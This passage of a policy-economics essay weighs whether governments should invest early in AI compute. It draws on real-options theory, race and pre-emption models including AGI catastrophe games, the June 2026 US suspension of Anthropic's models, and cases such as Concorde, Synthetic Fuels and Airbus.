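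If a government mistakenly counted this loss twice, taking 11% off the good outcome for two years of delay, waiting would still be worth 4.1. The reduction would have to be 35% to justify building now. In the investment formula, a payout rate of 5.5% and volatility of 40% give a threshold of about 2.9 times the cost.

In the same model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value, more than avoiding a year and a half of delay would. A ministry that might misjudge demand by half therefore has much more to gain from learning about demand first than from hurrying.

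A country could lose less than the investor by waiting, because the profits go to the owner, who may be foreign, while the country gets taxes, construction work and a few permanent jobs. But it could also lose more, because the investor can go elsewhere. In the model, a site in the Emirates is worth only 3.5% more than one in the United States, so a company that meets a long queue in one country may lose little by moving to another, while the first country loses the whole project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies that get computing power sooner to build better models, win more customers and then improve faster. Delay would mean losing that advantage, which rental prices for chips don't measure. Whether a country shares in the advantage depends on what its rivals do and whether it has its own model developer.

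Phillips-Robins and colleagues want governments to speed up permits and grid connections, but they don't use their result to argue for public spending. They think subsidising electricity for data centres would probably waste money, since the projects are profitable without subsidies.

### When building takes years

Long construction times complicate the decision to wait. If the British government waits two years for news and then starts building, it won't have running chips for almost five years. Economists disagree about what this implies.

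In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (1987), Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck modelled a company that spends money in stages, can't build faster than a certain rate and earns nothing until it finishes. They found that uncertainty raises the value a project needs before the company should start, even though the company can pause whenever the project's expected value falls. They also found that the ordinary net present value test could lead to far too much investment.

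Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange, in *Investment Lags* (1996), reached a different result for a company that has to decide several years before it can sell anything and can later abandon the project. Greater uncertainty can make such a company start sooner. If prices collapse, it can abandon the project and limit its loss. If prices soar, a company that hasn't started misses the high prices for as long as construction takes. Greater uncertainty therefore increases the possible gains more than the possible losses.

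Suppose that in the worked example construction takes two years, and the government pays 2 at the start for the site and building and 8 at the end for the chips. This split is realistic. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost, and the chips usually arrive last. The government gets the news about demand just before it has to pay for the chips. If the news is bad, it cancels the order and loses only the 2.

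Starting now is then worth −2 + 0.4 × (24 − 8) / 1.1 = 3.8. If the government begins only after good news, it pays the 2 after two years and the 8 after four, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (16 / 1.21 − 2 / 1.1) = 4.6. Waiting is still better, but by 0.7 instead of 3.1. Starting now becomes better if delay forfeits more than about 9% of the good outcome, or if the probability that the opportunity closes is above about 16%. Even if delay forfeits nothing, starting now is better once the prize exceeds about 47, down from 109.

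The result depends on the government's willingness to cancel. If it finishes the project whatever the news, starting now is worth only 1.6, and waiting is far better. Bar-Ilan and Strange's argument therefore supports starting a project that the government can really stop, which is close to buying an option, but not promising to finish one.

### Losing access

A country can also lose access to AI suddenly if another government cuts it off. This is the strongest case for early commitment, because a country that waits until then may be unable to respond for years. In June 2026 the United States showed that such a cut-off can happen.

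Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released two new models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

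The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that it had trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government accepted the changes and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

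By contrast, the government approved Mythos 5's return to a group of US organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other American and international partners at the end of the month. This was arguably the more worrying part of the episode for other countries, because during those days some American organisations had the strongest tool for finding weaknesses in software while foreign organisations that had been using it were still without it.

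The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to frontier models (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) used it as evidence that middle powers such as Japan and the European countries are exposed to decisions made elsewhere. The episode proves that the US government can stop foreigners using an American model within hours, and that it made no exception for allies. It is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen or how much harm it would do. The order wasn't aimed at any particular country. The models were three days old, so few users can have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's previous models were still available.

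The episode also gives little reason to build data centres. The order covered people wherever they were, so Fable 5 would have disappeared from a British-owned machine in Britain too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country hosting a data centre can tax and inspect it but doesn't control the models, and that a local copy falls behind without updates from its foreign developer. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 NVIDIA chips, so it too will remain exposed to US decisions.

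Suppose, however, that the £10 billion of public compute could fully protect the country. Building now would have to prevent an expected loss of more than £3.1 billion to beat waiting. If the chance of a serious cut-off were 10%, the damage prevented would have to exceed £31 billion, or about 1% of the UK's annual output. Only a cut-off during the two years when the early site is running and the later one isn't would count. An 18-day outage of two new models would do far less damage than that, but a year without any advanced American models might do enough.

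Governments have cheaper ways to limit the damage. One, which Brookings recommends, is to keep open-weight models as a fallback, since anyone can download and run them. Brookings notes that Chinese ones are close to the frontier and very cheap. Once a country has a copy, nobody can withdraw it. In a cut-off, the country would then lose only the difference in capability between the best model and the fallback, and for many public services that may be small. The loss would be larger in cyber defence, where a few months' lead can matter, and security agencies may refuse to use a Chinese model.

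Another precaution is to use several suppliers and software that can move easily between models. In June a customer could have switched from Fable 5 to a rival such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same evening. Switching works well against a company's failure, a price rise or an order that covers a single firm, but it wouldn't work against a US order covering every American developer.

Access contracts have a similar weakness. A contract can oblige a company to give notice, reserve capacity or keep an old version running, but Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. An agreement between governments could do more, since it would bind the government that issues such orders. Clifford's proposal to use compute in friendly countries relied on such agreements. Brookings points out that American firms in turn depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for chip-making machines,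 materials and memory, which gives Washington a reason for restraint, although Brookings recommends against using those supplies as a threat.

All these precautions need computing power. A government can download an open-weight model in hours, but a new data centre in Britain takes nearly three years, and an export order might block the chips for it. The United States imposed a licence requirement on sales of NVIDIA's H20 chips to China in 2025, then reversed the decision. Chips that a country already has would keep working. The risk of losing access therefore gives a government good reason to secure enough computing power early to run a fallback model for hospitals, defence and other essential services. Running such a model takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, and universities and commercial data centres may already have some of it.

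## Does a race with rivals justify moving first?

The government in the worked example has no rival, and it does better by waiting two years (5.1) than by building now (2.0). Suppose a second country faces the same choice, and that if one builds now while the other waits, the builder takes half of the other's good outcome because researchers, customers and firms settle there first. The table shows what one country can expect.

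| | Rival waits | Rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Wait | 5.1 | 0.7 |

Building now is better for each country whatever its rival does, so both build, and each expects 2.0 instead of the 5.1 it would have expected if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government's fear of the other is reasonable, but acting on it leaves the two countries 6.2 worse off in total.

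The result depends on how much of the other country's good outcome a first mover could take. If that share were less than about 32%, each country would do better by waiting, whatever the other did.

### How a rival uses up the value of waiting

Governments can choose any date, which makes the problem worse. Suppose two countries would both prefer to build in the fifth year, but whichever builds first gains at the other's expense. Each then has a reason to build a month before the other, then a month before that. This continues until building first is worth no more than building second. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that with two firms the threat of pre-emption (moving early to take a position before a rival does) makes the leader and the follower earn the same. The result does not always hold with more than two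 firms.

Advocates of early commitment often claim that the race is close and that the winner's prize is large. But in a close race between two equal rivals, the winner spends much of the prize's value on moving early.

Around 2000 several economists, including Grenadier, Huisman and Kort, combined this reasoning with the threshold rule for a lone investor. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, gave a version in which two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research on the same invention. The value of the patent rises and falls unpredictably. Each firm that has started has the same chance of success each year, and the first to succeed takes everything. The solution works backwards:

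1. Suppose that one firm, the leader, has already started. The follower now has a lone investor's problem, except that the leader may make the discovery at any moment. It starts once the patent is valuable enough.
2. The leader can predict when that will be. It can therefore work out what starting first is worth, which is a period as the only researcher and then an even contest.
3. While the patent is worth little, a firm would rather follow, and once the patent is worth more, it would rather lead. The leader starts at the value where it is indifferent. If it planned to start later, its rival would start just before it.

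Suppose that research costs 10, the interest rate is 4%, each active firm's success rate is 20% a year, and the patent's value has no upward trend. Weeds's formulas then give the following patent values for each decision.

| Patent value at which | 20% volatility | 50% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| A lone firm would break even | 12 | 12 |
| A lone firm starts | 24 | 59 |
| The first of two rivals starts | 12.6 | 16.7 |
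| The second rival starts | 29 | 45 |
| Both start, if they hold back together | not stable | 108 |

At 20% volatility, a firm that would otherwise wait until the patent is worth 24 starts at 12.6, barely above break-even, because the rival removes nearly all the value of waiting.

### When rivals hold back

At 50% volatility, both firms may wait longer than a lone firm would. A firm that starts research puts its rival's opportunity at risk, so the rival responds sooner than it otherwise would. A firm that foresees setting off this race may prefer to wait. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish.

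Joint delay is fragile because if either firm expects the other to start early, it should start first, and the leader then starts at 16.7 instead of 108. Weeds expects firms to settle on joint delay because both prefer it. Two firms that know each other well might manage that, but governments that distrust each other may not. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that late joint adoption can be stable if the gain from pre-empting is small enough.

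Uncertainty can also favour the early mover. *Strategic Growth Options* (Kulatilaka and Perotti, 1998) studies investments that make a firm better able to exploit later growth. Such a firm can win a larger share of the market because rivals either stay out or make room for a stronger competitor. The extra share is worth most when the market turns out to be large, so a wider range of outcomes raises the average value of having invested. When the advantage over rivals is strong, greater uncertainty encourages investment.

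The worked example shows the same effect. When only one government could build, widening the outcomes from 24 and 4 to 30 and 0 left the value of committing now at 2.0. If a first mover takes half of its rival's payoff in the good outcome, the same change raises the value of moving first from 6.8 to 8.0.

These results differ mainly because the economists made different assumptions about how much of its advantage a first mover keeps. In Weeds's model, the leader's advantage lasts only until the follower starts, after which both are equally likely to succeed. In Kulatilaka and Perotti's, the early investor keeps its stronger position. A government also needs to know whether it can be first. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that a firm with a tiny head start can pre-empt its rivals if they can't leapfrog it. In that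 case, a laggard that spends heavily to catch up may gain nothing.

### A race that could end in catastrophe

The most extreme case for moving first concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled two countries racing to deploy it. AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. With probability p it is safe, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. The country that doesn't deploy gets a share S of the value if all goes well. The expected payoffs are:

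Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The term for the catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, because a disaster caused by one country hits the other just as hard. It therefore disappears when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds:

I / ((1 − 2S)p)

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold. Suppose deployment costs 10, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table shows how large the prize must be before each decision-maker would deploy.

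| Decision-maker | Catastrophe costs each country 100 | Catastrophe costs each country 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A country in the race | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A country that deploys only if it expects to gain | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| A planner who counts both countries' losses | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If the prize is 24 and the catastrophe is a loss of 100, the leader expects to lose 10.8 and the follower expects to lose 20. So each country would rather deploy than let the other deploy, although neither would lose anything if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe makes this range wider.

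Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Suppose each country believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 80% and its rival's with probability 70%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the smallest prize for which a country would deploy falls from 12.5 to zero, because each country believes it is protecting the world by deploying first. Tan therefore expects that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race by itself, and might even speed it up.

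#### What the result depends on

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the follower kept a quarter of the value, the threshold would double to 25, so a country in the race would no longer deploy for a prize of 24. At a 40% share the threshold would reach the planner's 62.5, and at 50% neither country would want to go first. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute very large profits from AI.

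Liability instead raises the leader's costs. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D (200 in the example), paid only by the country that deploys, would make that country behave as the planner would. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum against human extinction, but thinks smaller deposits would still help and the rule could guide penalties for survivable disasters.

The formula for 2D doesn't quite match the scheme that Tan describes. It applies the penalty only if a catastrophe happens, whereas under the scheme a developer would lose its deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe followed. If that loss were certain, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example. Effective liability may therefore require a smaller penalty than Tan suggests, provided that somebody can enforce it against a state.

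A more basic assumption is that the rival will deploy if this country doesn't. Tan's model compares only leading with following, which leaves out the possibility that both countries hold back. This is why the model treats AGI differently from nuclear deterrence, where a larger catastrophe discourages a first strike because a country that holds back survives as long as nobody strikes. A country is likewise safe from an AGI disaster as long as nobody deploys. Tan defends the omission by saying that the race is already under way, and on the same grounds sets aside a 2025 model from RAND, an American research institute, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the gain from being first.

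Tan also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the question of how much waiting is worth to later research. The model therefore shows that countries may ignore a shared danger when each thinks the other is about to act, but not that they must race until they reach that moment.

### Can rivals stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which each competitor can respond when the other stops. Two firms develop a technology, and the further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm can stop developing at any time and keep earning money from what it has built, but it can't resume.

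If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where the percentage gain in profit from continuing no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. Beyond that point, a firm racing alone would stop, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will too.

In this model, the race ends sooner when the danger is greater, the opposite of Tan's result. In one example, the race ends within about 3.5 years if the risk of disaster starts at 20% a year, and within about 1.7 years if it starts at 40%.

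Restraint can fail when the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly. They may then keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain. Restraint also fails if each firm has too little confidence that the other is the kind that would ever stop. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first.

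*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the risk begins when AI capabilities get ahead of it. Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 12% and lowers its rival's by about 8%, and that safety research can keep up with half that speed. If all-out racing carries a risk equivalent to less than 2% a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 2% and 6%, they may settle into either racing or the safe pace. Above 6%, the safe pace is still an equilibrium, but racing by both firms isn't.

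Hidden progress makes pacing harder in the middle range. If firms release models a year after developing them, a firm that secretly speeds up can gain half a year's work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could reduce this advantage.

Whether shared danger restrains a race therefore depends on whether rivals can see and respond to each other's restraint. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

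The firms in both models care only about their own profits, so governments that also valued their citizens' lives should find restraint easier. But it may be harder for a government to verify what a foreign state is doing than for a company to watch its competitors. The models also concern how fast to develop or deploy dangerous AI, so a country can't use Tan's race to justify buying computers for its universities.

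### Who gains when the bet pays?

In the two-country example, a government that builds while its rival waits expects 6.8, and the rival expects 0.7. Together they expect 7.5, compared with 10.2 if both wait and 4.0 if both build. Moving first is therefore better for the country that does it but worse for the two countries combined.

Anyone who claims the bet is worth making should say for whom. A finance ministry might mean taxpayers, while a company asking for support might mean its shareholders. A security adviser may care more about keeping a rival from getting ahead than about the total gain, and would accept a smaller gain to do so.

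Competition between the leaders may give people in countries outside the race cheaper and better AI. But if the race ended in catastrophe, those countries would suffer without having had a chance to win. Tan's planner counts only the two racing countries. If it also counted a third country that stood to lose 100, its threshold would rise from 62.5 to 87.5. Such a country has good reason to want a slower race, and its government should be wary of describing an attempt to join the race as protection.

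### Middle powers start from behind

The race models above mostly assume two equal players. The UK and other middle powers, meaning countries besides the United States and China that have substantial resources, are behind both. Being behind can be a reason to wait, though governments often respond to it by hurrying.

Suppose a rival has already taken half of the country's good outcome and nothing the country does now will bring it back. That loss reduces the value of building now to 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 − 10 = −2.8, while waiting is still worth 0.7. If that half were instead still at risk, the government would prefer building now only if doing so had at least about a 73% chance of saving it.

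Späth (2026) distinguishes two races in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry. In Späth's view, the United States and China compete to be first, and coming second would be a serious loss for either that grows over time. Other states can't win that contest, but they don't need to, because they can get AI that is good enough for most purposes without developing frontier models.

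Späth's main evidence is that others catch up quickly. Citing a 2025 estimate, he reports that open-weight models match the best closed models within three to six months, compared with more than six months in early 2024. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The gap in performance widened between 2024 and 2025, but Späth considers it negligible for most of what a state would want to do.

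A six-month lead is worth little unless it produces a more lasting advantage. If a country's gains from AI arrived evenly over ten years, the first six months would account for about 6% of their total value at a 5% discount rate. In the base case of the worked example, building now makes sense only if waiting would forfeit at least 35% of the good outcome. A lead would have to last about three years to be worth that much.

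The calculation would be wrong if early leads compound, as the Carnegie researchers expect, or if a leader could use its AI to speed up its research. Späth warns that the quick catch-up is a recent pattern that may not continue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to stop rivals from distilling their models, and if they succeeded, countries that rely on open models would be left behind.

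Estimates of how far a country trails the leader are easier to find than estimates of what it earns by coming second. Späth describes what the United States or China would lose by coming second but doesn't estimate the loss, and Tan assumes a follower's share near zero. Six-month catch-up times suggest that followers can now use most of what the leaders develop, but they don't show who collects the profits. A government that relies on pre-emption should estimate both the follower's share and its own chance of being first, because the case for hurrying depends on them.

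Middle powers compete with one another on more equal terms, for example to host data centres, so pre-emption is a more realistic concern among them. But the winner may still gain little. The Carnegie estimates suggest that an investor may lose little by building elsewhere, so hosts may outbid one another until they have given away most of what they hoped to win, much as Fudenberg and Tirole's two firms do by moving too early.

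The need for skilled people may be a better reason to move early. Späth considers talent the most durable advantage in AI, because nobody can copy or stockpile it. Some estimates put the number of researchers who can build and advance frontier models below 1,000, and training such a researcher takes about a decade. One of the largest groups of them outside the United States is at Google DeepMind in London. But American companies have offered leading researchers contracts worth around $100 million, and at that price the €500 million the EU has set aside to attract researchers would pay for about five of them.

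## Can a failed commitment be undone?

In the worked example, the government loses 6 after bad news, because it can't recover any of the £10 billion. This is the small, capped loss that advocates have in mind. The government would lose less if it could sell what it bought, and more if it were unwilling to stop.

### What resale is worth

Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, showed that being able to resell favours early investment, while being able to expand later favours waiting. The right to resell is a put option, which limits losses if conditions worsen. The right to buy capacity later is a call option, which an investor gives up by building today. Most real projects include some of each.

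*Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) concludes from this that the value of waiting comes from the chance to build later. People often attribute that value to irreversibility, which only removes the put option that would have favored building now. A government that could never build later would have no reason to wait, however irreversible the project was.

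Suppose the government in the worked example can recover some of its money if the news is bad. The table gives the recovered sum in today's money. Waiting is worth 5.1 in every row.

| Recovered if the news is bad | Commit now |
|---|---|
| 4 or less | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4.4 |
| 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 5.6 |

Being able to sell the machine for less than 4 makes no difference, because it is worth 4 in use and the government would keep it. Committing now is as good as waiting only if the government can recover about 9.2 of the 10 in present value. Because the sale would happen two years later, the buyer would have to pay slightly more than the original price. Any benefit from using the machine before then lowers the price needed. If two years of light use were worth 2, a sale at about 7.9 would be enough.

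The cost of building later matters in a similar way. If the government can recover only the 4, the price of the same capacity would have to rise from 10 to 18.5 in two years for committing now to be as good as waiting. If it could recover 7, a rise to about 13.6 would be enough.

Dixit and Pindyck's formula for a project that the investor cannot resell supports the same conclusion. In the earlier case, the investor should wait until the project is worth 3.7 times its cost. That threshold falls to 2.2 times if the building cost rises by 10% a year, and to 1.6 times if it rises by 20%. Dixit and Pindyck had in mind resources that rivals use up, such as land and mineral reserves. In AI, sites with a working grid connection are a close match.

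### Selling when everyone else is selling

The value of resale depends on who would buy after bad news. In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a steelmaker wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when nobody will pay much for one.

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turns coal into gas, shows how little a government can recover up front when it sells a failed project. The plant cost about $2 billion, most of which its owners borrowed with a US government guarantee. Energy prices fell, the owners abandoned the project in 1985, and the Department of Energy had to cover about $1.5 billion of debt. In 1988 the department sold the plant to an electricity co-operative for $85 million and a share of later profits. The up-front price was about 4% of the construction cost, although the plant went on producing gas for decades.

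A government could rent or sell unwanted AI chips at a good price if the problem were local, for example if British hospitals and universities didn't want the machine while foreign companies were short of capacity. But if AI disappointed everywhere, many other owners would be selling at the same time. Clifford's passage is about this second case, where AI progress slows. Resale therefore protects a government least in the scenario where the loss is supposed to be small.

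### How long do chips keep their value?

Chips matter most to the calculation because they account for 8 of the 10 that the government spends.

In 2025 investors began to argue about how long AI chips stay useful. Companies spread the cost of a machine over its expected life, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits. At the start of the year Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumed server life to five and a half years the same month. In November Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued that a product cycle of two to three years could not justify such long lives for AI chips. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. NVIDIA replied in a memo to analysts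 that its customers typically depreciate its chips over four to six years, and that chips it launched in 2020 were still running at high utilisation.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for a government relying on resale. Suppose the chips lose value evenly over their life and the government recovers the full 2 it spent on the site and building.

| Assumed life of the chips | Chips worth after two years | Total recovered |
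|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 4.7 |

Even the longest chip life leaves the government well short of 9.2. Both sides of the dispute could be partly right, because a chip can run for six years and still lose most of its rental value in three.

A used chip's market price can differ from its value on an accounting schedule, because buyers pay for the rent it can still earn, less the cost of its electricity. Amazon's cloud business cut rental prices for some of its NVIDIA machines by up to 45% in June 2025, and a cut like that also lowers the value of similar chips elsewhere. A shortage raises their value. Alphabet was short of capacity in 2026, and a government selling chips in such a year might get more than the table suggests.

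Dixit and Pindyck distinguish the initial gap between an asset's purchase and resale prices from the widening of that gap over time. Both apply to chips. Even nearly new chips sell at a discount because buyers can't easily tell how hard the last owner ran them, and each new generation makes older chips less attractive. A government also can't simply sell to the highest bidder, because US export rules can still apply to chips after they leave the United States.

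Falling prices also make waiting more attractive. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2024 that AI hardware gives about 30% more performance per dollar each year. If that continued for two years, the chips in the example would cost 4.7 instead of 8, and the value of waiting would rise from 5.1 to 6.3, assuming the capacity is still worth 24 when it arrives. If the work it does also becomes cheaper to buy elsewhere, the capacity will be worth less and much of that advantage will disappear.

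### Buildings, power, people and shares

A data centre building can last much longer than the machines inside it. The building near Edinburgh that houses the UK's national supercomputer opened in 1976 as a regional computing centre. According to EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, it became a regional office for the Guinness brewing company in 1987 and a virtual-reality laboratory in 1997, and reopened for supercomputers in 2005. But a building is cheap to reuse only if its power and cooling suit the new equipment. In the extension that EPCC is now building there, about 70% of the space goes to cooling and electrical equipment, and a future owner might have to replace much of that equipment.

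Power connections may keep their value best. EPCC installed a 30-megavolt-ampere supply in 2020, long before it knew which machine would use it, and says the investment made the site suitable for the next national supercomputer. When new users must queue for a grid connection, an existing one can be worth more than it cost. The government can realise that value by passing the site to another user, unless it has promised the power to one customer for decades.

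However, buildings and connections cannot be moved. During the war with Iran in March 2026, drones struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. If, on average, half of a site's value were still to come over the Carnegie model's twelve years, an extra 0.6% annual chance of losing the site outright would cancel the Emirates' 3.5% advantage over the United States in that model. A British or French government that builds at home faces much less of this danger, but one that secures capacity abroad takes on the host country's risks along with its cheap electricity.

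The government can't sell its staff's skills, but the country may still keep them after a project fails. An engineer who learned to run a cluster of 10,000 chips at a public laboratory can do the same job for a bank. The economy would then have gained a trained engineer, even though a finance ministry would record the salary as lost. The country can keep these skills if the engineers stay, but they are easy to lose, since a team that breaks up during a two-year pause may not come back.

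Money invested in AI companies' shares looks easier to recover because the owner can sell them, but a young lab's shares have no regular market, and they will be worth least when AI has disappointed or the lab has fallen behind. Shares do limit the loss, since a shareholder doesn't have to pay the company's debts. Investing through a fund can tie money up for longer. In June 2026 the state-owned British Business Bank agreed in principle to invest up to £150 million in a fund for UK AI hardware companies, its largest fund investment so far. Investors in such funds usually can't withdraw their money for about ten years.

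### Sunk costs and lock-in

A sunk cost is no reason to continue a failed project, but the cost of leaving can be, because the government hasn't paid it yet. People often confuse the two, since a minister can cite either as a reason it is too late to stop.

Suppose that, after bad news, a public machine costs 1.5 a year to run and gives benefits worth 1 a year. With four years left on the operator's contract, continuing would lose 2 in total. The government should leave if the contract charges 1.2 for leaving early and stay if it charges 2.5, and the original £10 billion doesn't affect either decision.

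The exit charge belongs in the decision to build. If bad news leads the government to close the machine at once and pay the 1.2 charge, it loses 11.2 instead of 6, and the expected value of committing now falls from 2.0 to −1.1. Lock-in can therefore make the loss bigger than the original outlay, and advocates who say the loss is capped at the budget are assuming that leaving costs nothing.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, became the standard example of throwing good money after bad, which biologists call the "Concorde fallacy". Its estimated cost grew from about £150 million to more than £1 billion, and only 14 aircraft entered service with airlines. But the British government also had a sound reason to continue, because the treaty it signed with France in 1962 had no cancellation clause. When a new Labour government wanted to leave in 1964,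 its lawyers warned that France could sue. Ministers might have had to concede very little to get a break clause when they negotiated the treaty.

### Do governments stop failing projects?

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, provides the best-known evidence that people do consider sunk costs. In one experiment, they asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar couldn't detect. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the budget. Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 people whether to spend the same sum on the same inferior plane, without mentioning earlier spending, and only 10 agreed.

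In another experiment, which used real money, a university theatre randomly charged its first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. Those who paid the full $15 went to 4.1 of the first five plays on average, and the other two groups went to about 3.3. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season.

The sunk-cost effect isn't universal. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) sold water purifier to households in Zambia and gave some of them a surprise discount after they had agreed to buy. They found no evidence that paying more made people use it more. Choices about imaginary aeroplanes and theatre tickets are also very different from cabinet decisions. Still, Arkes and Blumer quote US senators who argued that stopping work on the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, an unfinished canal, would waste the $1.1 billion already spent, and the government went on to finish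 it.

A minister may also have political reasons to continue. Cancelling makes the failure public at once, while continuing leaves a successor to deal with it. The builders and the host region will fight to keep the project, but each taxpayer would save only a few pounds from cancelling it and so has little reason to notice.

A small chance of a rescue attempt can greatly reduce the expected value of committing now. Suppose the government in the worked example responds to bad news by spending another 5 on improvements that add only 1 to the machine's value. If it always does so, the expected value of committing now falls from 2.0 to −0.4. If it does so half the time, the expected value falls to 0.8.

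In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued that managers often call a project an option when they have no credible way to end it. The owner of a financial option can see the share price and knows the expiry date. The manager of a new technology sees only that the first attempt has not worked, and can always try another design or group of customers. Each attempt may be reasonable, but no result proves that the project has failed. Adner and Levinthal thought option reasoning works best when the information comes from outside the project and the manager has set the conditions for stopping in advance.

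A national AI programme can easily start without defining what would count as failure. A ministry might buy chips to train a national language model, use them for research when the model attracts few users, and finally defend them as protection against foreign control. All three may be good uses, but unless the ministry defined failure at the start, it cannot tell a sensible change of plan from an excuse.

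#### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The US government did stop one very large bet, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Congress created it in June 1980, after two oil shocks, to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. Congress initially authorised up to $20 billion and set production goals of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. The case for the corporation resembled an asymmetric bet. If oil became scarce, America would need an alternative that took years to build, and if it didn't, the country would have paid for insurance.

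Oil prices peaked in 1981 and then fell. In May 1982 Exxon abandoned a huge shale project in Colorado and laid off more than 2,000 workers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation continued for more than three years, but it struggled to find companies worth supporting and committed only a small part of its money. Congress abolished it in December 1985, when it was still far from its production goals.

The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation failed as an energy programme, but as a bet it lost far less than its sponsors had been ready to spend. This was largely because it mostly promised to guarantee loans and top up the price that producers received, so it paid little when companies didn't build. Falling oil prices also provided a clear signal from outside the programme, as Adner and Levinthal recommend. A government that had built the plants itself in 1980 would have had neither protection.

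#### Airbus

Airbus might not have survived a strict rule for stopping. France and Germany launched its first airliner, the A300, in 1969 to compete with the American manufacturers that dominated the market. Governments lent much of the development cost and expected repayment from a charge on each aircraft sold, so they would lose the money if the aircraft failed. The A300 entered service in 1974 but sold badly, and in the mid-1970s Airbus went more than a year without a new customer. It then lent four aircraft to Eastern Airlines, an American carrier, for a six-month trial, and Eastern ordered 23 in 1978.

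The A320, which followed in the 1980s, made Airbus a lasting success. In October 2025 the A320 family overtook Boeing's 737 as the most delivered jet airliner in history. The support was expensive and led to a long trade dispute. World Trade Organization judges found that some of the loans were illegal subsidies, and in 2019 the organisation allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year. The governments also backed the A380, a giant airliner that Airbus stopped building in 2021 after delivering 251. Even so, Europe got the permanent place it had wanted in an industry with very few producers.

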